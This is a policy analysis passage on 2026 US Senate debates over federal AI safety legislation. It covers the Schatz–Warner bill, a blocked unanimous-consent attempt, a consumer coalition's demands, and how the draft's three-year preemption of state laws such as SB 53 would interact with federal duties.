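Senate negotiators went further in bipartisan talks, debating whether to make companies show that they take reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). That would move some of the burden of proof to the developer, as drug approval does. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The talks had stalled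 by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass the Schatz–Warner bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can stop. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the attempt shows almost nothing about how a majority would vote. President Trump's opposition to regulation is a bigger obstacle, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links that opposition to the lack of consensus in Congress.

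Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants rules in place before something "horrifying" happens. Congress passed the 1938 drug law only after the sulfanilamide deaths, which supports his point. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made a broader case in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws.

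The last request conflicts with the June draft, which would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The draft's stated reason is that AI development matters to the whole economy and to international competition, and so needs uniform federal oversight. Developers face a growing number of state laws, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, overlap heavily, so following all three is less of a burden than it would be if their requirements differed. When the draft appeared, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

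States would keep more power than the word "override" implies. The draft leaves general laws in place, so California could still bring its current suit against OpenAI under unfair competition and nuisance law. State attorneys general could also enforce the new federal duties. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause, and a cheap federal settlement might end it.

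The timing is harder to defend, because the bar on state laws would start as soon as the act passed, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety plan and hire an auditor. Much of SB 53 could lapse in the meantime with nothing in its place. The federal duties would expire three years after the act passed, so they might apply for only two years. Congress could remove the gap by starting the bar on the day the federal duties begin.
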